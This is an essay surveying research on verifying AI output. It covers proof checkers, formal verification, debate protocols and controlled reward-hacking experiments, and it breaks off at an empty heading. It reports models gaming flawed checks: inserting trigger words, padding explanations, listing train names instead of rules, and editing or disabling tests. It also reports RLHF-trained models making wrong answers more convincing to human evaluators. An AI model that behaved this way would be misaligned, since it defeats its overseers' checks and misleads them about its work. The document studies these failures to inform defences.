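Customers of a hosted language model usually can't tell whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper one. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry partners, lets them check (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The provider first commits to the model's weights, then attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. The customer can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17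 seconds, but generating the proofs carries an overhead of about 72 times per GPU. The proof certifies only which model produced the reply, so a false reply from the right model also gets a valid proof. The team proved the protocol sound but doesn't guarantee that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Proposals to delegate work to AI often rely on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing it. In computer science, this intuition comes largely from NP, the class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this proves little, because NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually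 halts. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the person who asked for the program can reject any submission that doesn't obviously halt, so they don't have to judge every possible submission. This makes a sound check possible, though the check will also reject many programs that do halt. For instance, a checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursion will never accept one that runs forever, but it will reject most useful software.

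The owner can also ask the decider for evidence. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody has a fast general method for confirming that the result is a product of exactly two primes. If the decider also submits the primes, the check is quick. The halting example refutes the claim that whatever a decider submits will be easy to check, but owners may still be able to get checkable work by requiring evidence, as long as they can do without good work that lacks it.

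Wentworth's stronger argument is that verification is hard when it has to work for every possible input, and that an adversary, even an implicit one, will look for inputs that fool the verifier and the person relying on it. Sending back unclear work doesn't help if the bad work looks clear. This is a good objection to having a person judge whether a program "obviously halts", since that judgment may have many false accepts for an adversary to find. It isn't a good objection to the rule against loops, which has no false accepts.

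Christiano accepts that an attacker, who can hide a flaw in one place, has an advantage over a defender, who has to look everywhere. But a software vulnerability that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. The owner could therefore have other AI systems search for flaws and check only what they report. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that he would usually expect not to notice such examples even if they existed, so not having seen any is very weak evidence against them. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, for instance when someone successfully attacks the program. He had also looked at some results of a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behavior, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly easily once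 someone pointed them out.

The critics Christiano has in mind are useful because they can prove that a program has a flaw, which takes only one working attack. Showing that it has no flaws requires ruling them out on every input. A lack of reports is evidence of this only to the extent that the critics would have found a flaw and had a reason to report it. The owner still has to judge how capable and honest the critics are. It may be possible to measure both, but a check that depends on those measurements isn't sound.

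Wentworth also argues that people can't easily verify every property they care about. Sitting in a chair shows that it holds a person's weight. If its height or angle causes a sore neck, the soreness comes much later and is hard to trace back to the chair. Others replied that the main thing people want from a chair is still easy to check, and most chairs are indeed fine. But a manufacturer rewarded only for passing a one-minute sitting test has no reason to spend anything on preventing sore necks.

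### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, a language for writing mathematics and software specifications, has a small core program called the kernel that checks every step of a proof. The kernel can therefore verify a claim about infinitely many cases, which no number of tests can do. According to *Checking the Checkers*, an earlier survey of reinforcement learning presented training on verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

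The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't certify that the statement expresses what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looks for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Its automated checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. In 398 cases, the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate of an error, such as a counterexample to the "theorem".

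These aren't error rates. The same defect may appear several times because the versions overlap, and most findings are only warnings, for example about a division that doesn't exclude a divisor of zero. Half of the 398 proven defects involve axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) in a single collection, ProverBench.

Many of the defects come from small differences between ordinary and formal mathematics. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so the statement a − b + b = a is false when b is larger than a. Other problems leave out a condition or require only half of the original result. An earlier version of one problem had contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a solver could give a valid proof without doing any of the intended mathematics.

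Such defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed problems that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak, and therefore too easy, lowered the provers' scores.

Some evidence also suggests that provers end up exploiting the gaps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof. An honest search could easily have the same result, since the weaker statement was easier to prove. In at least three other cases, proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement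 learning, relied on a bug in older versions of Lean. The bug lay outside the kernel and allowed Lean to report success for a proof that had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained in this way will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they do show that the check depends on the software around the kernel, even when the kernel itself is sound.

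Researchers have started to test the statements as well as the proofs. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automated test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the same proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The project added the test after a review of one proof found two assumptions that could not both hold, even though a translation of the formal statement back into ordinary mathematical language had been judged faithful to the original.

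*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, used an optimizer for the same purpose. Its formalization relied on results from published papers, and an error in any of them could have made the formalization inconsistent. The researchers had a GPT-6-Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible, or to refute one of the published results. Proving the stronger theorem would have been a warning sign, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. The agent failed to prove it, but did find wrong claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then removed their dependence on the sources one by one by proving the results in Lean. How much reassurance a failed attack like this provides depends on how capable the attacker is.

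A correct statement can still be the wrong one to prove. *ProofVMM* (2026), a proposed method for auditing Lean projects, examined one contribution with 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel had checked. None of them was a step toward the result the project wanted, which remained unproved, so rating the contribution by how many of its theorems passed would have overstated its progress. At one point the AI agent had spent several turns on lemmas that treated the number 1,152 in the project's files as a count of input vectors, when it counted something else.

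### A case where the claim is precise

Proof checkers work best when the property is simple and someone other than the decider chose it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and report any crash. Anthropic turned the tests' expected outcome into a formal property. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them.

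EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 of these test programs will not crash, fail an assertion or make a memory error on any input under 64 megabytes, at least on the single-threaded RISC-V and Linux system that the researchers modeled. A fuzz test only covers the inputs it tries, so a decider could in principle write code that fails on the others. The proofs cover every input below the size limit, so it makes no difference whether the decider knows how the check works.

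Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of these proofs at a billion lines. Nobody could read that much, but nobody has to, because the proof checker's kernel checks them. He writes that people do have to trust the formal description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. He credits the project with proving its results about the compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But he would like people to name the properties someone has proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". Readers used to be able to assume that researchers hadn't proved something trivial, because proofs took so much work and reputations depended on them. He thinks that assumption no longer works now that AI can produce proofs in bulk.

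A program that ignores its input and exits would also satisfy the no-crash property. Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries, and proving the property doesn't by itself show whether a patch repaired a feature or disabled it. This problem doesn't arise where Claude proved the property without changing the code.

A decider who also writes the specification has much more freedom. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team had a model formalize a piece of the company's software, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but they say it does not show whether the code is correct. Proofs are now easy to produce, they argue, so the hard part is choosing the specification, the model of the system and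 the assumptions. If the system under review also makes those choices, it sets the standard it is checked against.

### Guarantees for claims nobody has formalized

Most decisions that people want to delegate have no formal specification. One way to check such decisions is to train the check against an opponent. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and co-authors at OpenAI did this with a *prover-verifier game* on grade-school math problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was right, a "helpful" prover to write right solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it would accept. Over successive rounds, the verifier became more robust to misleading solutions, and the helpful prover became more accurate.

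As training went on, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The verifier has been shown to be robust only against the opponents it was tested against, so the results set no limit on what a stronger opponent could get past it.

*Self-proving models*, which Noga Amit and co-authors proposed in the same year, keep the guarantee but drop the informal claims. The model must prove each answer to a fixed, sound verification algorithm. One of their examples is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, a model might answer 18 and add that 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide the left side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger. A wrong answer never passes, however the model was trained.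 Training only affects how often the model proves a correct one.

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, is the most ambitious attempt to bring soundness to human judgment. Two AI systems argue about an answer, repeatedly narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

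Debate works if an honest critic can find the faulty step in an argument. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the faulty one. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that x isn't prime, so the critic knows that one of the claims is false. To identify which one, the critic would have to factor x, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also come up in experiments with debate.

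A 2024 version of debate avoided the problem by requiring the debater to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For the program change, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up most of the savings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part that the estimator got wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

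Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover loses because it can't identify the false part. Whichever part it picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obscures the next round in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point, and the prover's reward shrinks with it.

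Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own against any dishonest prover without vastly more computation, even if the argument is obfuscated. The cost is that some honest arguments lose too. An argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority survives the loss of a few flawed studies. Their measure of instability, ρ, is 4 in that case, while for an argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails, it is 100. When an argument is too unstable, the protocol rejects it, because it can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones. (The definition of stability in an earlier version contained an error that broke the main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it.)

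The guarantee is also weaker than Freivalds' because his limit applies to each wrong product separately, while the limit on a dishonest prover's reward is an average over questions. A prover that is wrong on one question in 1,000 loses about a thousandth of its reward, and it may have chosen that question deliberately.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. To guarantee 95 percent accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels of argument, the formula for the estimator's size includes a factor of about 170 billion. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained estimator might be far smaller. Its reliability would then rest on experiments rather than the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the final human judgments are correct, so it doesn't protect against a claim that fools a person even though it is small enough for them to judge.

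## Controlled experiments in which the right answer is known

Most checks that people use aren't sound, so only experiments can show how well they work when a decider optimizes against them. Such an experiment needs a second check that makes no mistakes, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the answers got better or the errors got harder to spot. But people mostly use flawed checks where they have nothing better.

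Researchers choose tasks for which a computer can work out the right answer, then hide that answer from the model. They reward the model using a flawed check and score the same answers with an exact check whose results only they see. If the reward keeps rising while true accuracy stalls or falls, the model is learning to give wrong answers that pass the flawed check. A control run with the exact check as the reward shows how well the model could have done.

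### How one word ruined an arithmetic model

Egashira and colleagues, who drew the distinction between random and systematic errors, trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At first, the models got about one sum in five right. In each run, the researchers introduced one kind of error into an otherwise perfect check.

The results fall into four categories. In *ideal* training, the model learns as it would with an exact check. In a *delay*, it learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate. In a *plateau*, it improves and then stalls at a lower accuracy. In a *collapse*, it gets worse, sometimes until almost none of its answers are right.

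| Planted error | Qwen, right after training | OLMo, right after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fails right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes every answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
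| Passes every answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

False rejects did little lasting damage, even when a check rejected every correct answer written in English. That check rejected nearly everything at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both then learned arithmetic.

The plateaus occurred because training that compares answers to the same question needs some answers to pass and some to fail. With the check that accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50 of 500, so the models had little left to learn from.

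The collapse is stranger, because a model could have put "python" into an otherwise normal answer and still done the sum. The models opened with "Certainly" and then calculated mostly correctly, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program followed by its output. Nothing ran the program, so the output was made up. One model gave about −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

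### Why the initial error rate predicted so little

To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. If S is the set of answers that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y according to the exact check, then

C(t) = (1/|S|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S

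Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time. A right answer then has an advantage of 2, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If answers with the trigger are right 30 percent of the time, C is 0.25. If they are right 10 percent of the time, C is −0.25.

The researchers then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four show the pattern:

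| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, but one did no harm and the other left a model that only repeated its instructions. Right answers also earn the full reward, so they compete with the triggered ones. A rare trigger that tends to come with wrong answers disappears, while a common one can displace the right answers. The effect of the 2 percent check also depended on how the decider started out.

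An error rate measured before training leaves out all of this. In one comparison, the researchers halved the error range of the check that passed near misses, so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. The narrower check made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained on it did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. In another run, a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" and learned as if its check were perfect.

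Conditional advantage would be a useful warning, but computing it requires the exact check and a known trigger, and an owner who had both could already fix the flaw.

Occasional access to an exact check helped. When Egashira and colleagues used it for one step in ten, the plateaus mostly became delays. The "python" collapse still happened, but more slowly, and preventing it took the exact check on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger, because they learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Although the models had become accurate, the flawed check ended up passing everything, so a pass no longer showed whether an answer was right.

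Making the flaw unreliable also helped. When "python" worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. The main results held with other random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Explanations that cite everything

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for something an owner could measure before training. Their task uses access policies, lists of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's actions. Each policy bases its decision on ten features of a request, such as the user's role, the tool and whether the message contains passwords. A model is given the policy, a request and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

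There are 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can try them all and find which features mattered. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any one of the set is removed. An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Its recall is the largest share of any single reason that it covers. True quality is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length or a misstated decision.

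The researchers degraded this check in seven ways, each modeled on a common practice. For each version, they measured the *selection error*, which is how often the explanation with the lower true quality gets the higher score when two are compared. Tied scores count as half an error, so a coin flip has a selection error of 0.5. They also recorded whether each version was *optimistic*, scoring explanations above their true quality on average, or *pessimistic*, scoring them below it.

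The model had a true quality of 0.731 before training against any of these checks. The table shows its true quality after training, with two figures where the researchers did two runs.

| Check | Selection error | Average score minus true quality | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Looks only at the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Asks whether the cited features guarantee the decision (sufficiency) | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
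| Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations, because citing more features can never make a set less sufficient. One late explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. The check gave it a perfect score, but its true quality was 0.55. In the first run, the check's average score on unseen policies reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model also padded its explanations under the recall-only check.

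The check on the stated decision failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly and passed. As a result, the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The outdated policy gave wrong scores but did no clear harm, because it mostly ranked the explanations correctly.

Arunkumar and colleagues fit a formula to the damage, meaning the true quality lost relative to training with the exact check:

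damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough for the model to learn something. The fitted β is 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, with s = 0.209 and u = 0.547, the formula gives 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the check on the stated decision, the formula gives about 0.07, less than half the actual damage of 0.158.

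They conclude that optimism is worse, and recommend pessimistic checks to an owner who has to choose. But the sufficiency check did almost the same total damage as the noisy check, which misread 15 percent of features. The sufficiency check's β was larger mostly because it did that damage in fewer effective steps. A better reason for the advice is that the noisy check's scores ended up below true quality, so they gave nobody false confidence.

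The researchers did a first audit before any training and predicted in writing that the sufficiency check would lead to padding, though the prediction has no timestamp. The selection errors in the table come from a second audit, which they did after the original runs, so the formula was fitted in hindsight. The formula also needs u, which takes a short trial run to estimate.

For the replication, which was a fairer test, Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training software and used new hardware, a second model and several other new settings. Of the 16 registered predictions they could score, nine held. The sufficiency check lowered true quality in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the model padded again. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an original average of 0.218. The formula had predicted damage of 0.311 for the first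 of these runs, but the result was 0.084. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the precision of the model's weights and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for it.

The ordering of optimistic and pessimistic checks held up, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. An owner can therefore use the audit as a guide to which checks to worry about, but not to estimate how much quality they would lose. The audit also depends on the sample explanations the auditor writes. This one included padded explanations, so it could detect whether a check favored padding. An audit of the arithmetic check would have missed the effect of "python" unless somebody had thought to try that word.

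The quality measure, though exact, hardly penalized padding on five real policies that the padding model had not seen before. The model cited nearly everything when explaining them and still got the highest average quality of six models, though not by a significant margin.

### A list that passes for a rule

A model can find a flaw in a check even if nobody planted it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and has to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual check applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it gives the right direction for each one. A model can pass without finding any rule by listing the names of the eastbound trains.

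To catch this, the researchers added an *isomorphic* check, which renames all the trains and cars but keeps their colors and other properties. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Some of GPT-5's answers disguised the list as a rule that named particular cars instead of describing them, and the check caught these too.

Each model attempted 250 puzzles at the hardest level. Counting as wrong every answer that failed the isomorphic check, the results show how much the usual check's false-accept rate depended on the model:

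| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that passed the usual check | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 248 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | about 125 | 1 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | about 140 | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 nano | about 242 | 184 | 76% |

An evaluator who measured this check on GPT-4o would have found no false accepts. GPT-5 mini used the trick more as its thinking effort increased, producing no lists at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, in total across all difficulty levels. But GPT-5, the most capable model, almost never used the trick, even on puzzles it couldn't solve.

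Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR because none of the models trained without it produced any. This comparison is weak. OpenAI hasn't published its training methods, so the researchers had to guess which of its models had used RLVR. Two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also produced no lists. OLMo 3.1 produced 13 lists in 1,000 puzzles, while its predecessor, which had less of the same training, produced none.

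Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the usual check and the other with the isomorphic one. In the run with the usual check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the usual check's score kept climbing while the isomorphic score leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. Comparing the scores only during the first 200 steps would have shown nothing wrong. In the run with the isomorphic check, the gap stayed near zero.

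The isomorphic check closes one loophole, but perhaps not all of them. A model could describe each eastbound train separately by its colors and shapes, without finding what the trains have in common, and its answer would still pass after the renaming.

### Models that can rewrite the test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models a more direct way to cheat. In the Countdown game, a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and can edit both. Its reward depends on whether the test passes after any edits. A hidden check compares the answer with the original problem.

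Only two of eight models learned to cheat from this reward alone. The other six improved at the game, even though cheating would have been easier. In a common preparatory step, the researchers then trained those six to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these cheated.

After this, the models still hardly cheated at first. Once training with the reward began, cheating peaked at 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated more than 96 percent of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and the smaller models cheated less than 20 percent of the time, even though all the models had the same loophole and the same examples.

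A second experiment varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. Models given a larger share started to cheat earlier. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time whether the share was 5, 10 or 20 percent. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19 percent of the time when the share was 5 percent, and roughly half the time when it was larger.

These results fit the finding that a trigger's initial frequency matters, since a few copied examples can make a rare behavior common enough for training to reinforce. Here, the examples were outputs that the check had wrongly accepted. Imitation also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, disabled the test, while a smaller model that discovered cheating by itself changed the target number to one it could reach.

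*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game to test a remedy. It trained models with a second reward for resembling a set of demonstrations, a tenth of which contained cheating. These models cheated very little and did nearly as well as one trained directly on the true result. The remedy depends on the demonstrations being mostly good, and the paper doesn't claim the remedy will always prevent cheating.

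### Selection with a learned check and with execution

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested selection without any training. They generated tiny programs from six operations, such as "add 1" and "square". Each task had a hidden target program, and a candidate's true quality was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the target's. One check ran the candidate on all eight inputs. The other was a simple statistical model that estimated quality from the program's text after learning from 1,000 scored examples.

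With a single random candidate, average quality was 0.079. When the researchers generated 2,048 candidates and kept the one that performed best when run, average quality rose to 0.831. When they instead kept the candidate that the learned check scored highest, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. Nearly all of the extra search went into finding programs that the learned check overrated.

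They also preregistered a larger version, with about 10 billion possible programs, where they expected the same collapse but didn't find it. With a weak learned check, quality leveled off at about 0.19. With a stronger one, it rose from 0.056 to 0.357 at 4,096 candidates and was still rising. Even the stronger check reached only 59 percent of the quality that running the programs would have achieved, so a flawed check lost much of the benefit of searching but didn't make the results worse.

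Training did more damage. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small Qwen model to write Python with four different rewards. One came from a learned check that stayed fixed. Two came from copies of that check that the researchers updated every 25 steps, one with real test results for a tenth of the recent programs and the other with an AI judge's estimates for the same share. The fourth was the real test result.

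| Reward | Final score from the reward | Final share of real tests passed | Highest share during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learned check | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Updated from an AI judge | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Updated from real results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed check, the reward kept rising while the programs shrank to about 17 tokens and nearly all stopped working. Updating the check from real results prevented most of this and needed only a tenth of the test runs. But the model rewarded for real results also ended well below its peak. A flawed check can't explain that, so some of the decline in the other runs may have come from unstable training. The table covers only one run per reward.

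The check's errors on the programs the researchers tested were almost uncorrelated with the gap between reward and reality (rank correlation 0.06). The researchers had hoped to use these errors to detect when the gap was growing.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws that nobody had planted. MBPP is a widely used collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and its extended version, MBPP+, adds roughly a hundred more per task. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra ones. Zhang ran each kind of training five times and registered the main comparison in advance.

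The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on tasks the models hadn't trained on, the models rewarded by the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang could rule out a difference larger than about 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence. The leaky tests exaggerated progress but hardly changed what the models learned.

The extra tests aren't an exact check, so Zhang went through all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them. Of these, 47.57 percent were verifiably wrong, which means the original tests had rewarded more than 1,300 programs that had real bugs. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or for technical reasons.

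The models didn't seem to be learning to write such programs. Before any training, they already made the same kinds of mistakes in the same places. The share of rewarded programs that were false accepts stayed flat over 400 steps. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no increase in that share. The test was fairly sensitive for one of them, but for the other it would have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run about 63 percent of the time.

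The "python" flaw destroyed a model while hundreds of real bugs did almost nothing, most likely because "python" worked on every question. Listing the trains and rewriting the test in Countdown also worked on every question, so a model that stumbled on one of these tricks once could use it everywhere. But a gap in one MBPP task's tests rewards a particular wrong program for that task, which is useless for the next. *Checking the Checkers* similarly finds that errors tied to particular inputs tend to erode accuracy slowly or stay contained.

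The rewards also did little to favor buggy programs. When correct and wrong programs for the same task both passed, they earned the same reward, so training didn't favor the wrong ones. It did so only when every passing program was wrong, which happened in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing program. On average, the MBPP tests still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, so Youden's J was above zero. The random-error theory predicts that false accepts won't spread in that case.

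A model could still learn a general trick against such tests, such as guessing what they are likely to check and writing code that handles only those cases. Zhang found no sign of this, but the models may have been too small to discover such a trick.

### Small models and planted flaws

Nearly all the models in these training experiments had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. They trained for hundreds of steps on short tasks. Leading AI systems are far more capable, and their developers train them on longer tasks, where there are more ways to pass the check without being right.

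This could bias the results in either direction. A stronger model may find gaps that a small one would miss, so Zhang's reassuring result may not carry over. But a stronger model can also earn more of its reward by doing the task properly, which may be part of why GPT-5 made so few lists. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the weakest model in their replication was too poor at the task to show clear damage until they gave it more preparation.

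Planted flaws are also unusually easy to exploit. If a check passes everything containing a certain word, the model can beat it every time with one simple trick. Real checks can have several flaws, each exploitable only some of the time, and even a 50 percent chance of failure was enough to stop the models from exploiting "python". On the other hand, researchers plant flaws they have already thought of. The cheating solutions from o4-mini and the lists of trains came from models that found their own way past a check.

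Requiring an exact answer also limits what these experiments can cover. A computer can work out the answers for arithmetic, small programs and access policies with little computation. For a business plan or a research direction, there is no hidden exact check to compare the reward with, so an experimenter could see the score rise without knowing whether the decisions were improving.

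## Experiments with human and AI judges

When no program can determine whether a decision is right, a judge has to check it. Researchers usually count a judge's mistakes using questions whose answers they know but withhold from the judge.

### People judging a model trained for approval

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings provides the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

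In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, a model of similar size wrote a program, and students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests. The 45 evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model.

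For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They counted a program as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

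| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly got more answers right. In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-accept rates only on questions that both versions of the model answered wrongly, so the increase in those rates came from the wrong answers becoming more convincing.

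The evaluators worked at least as hard when checking the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not available to the model.

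### A dispute about the reading results

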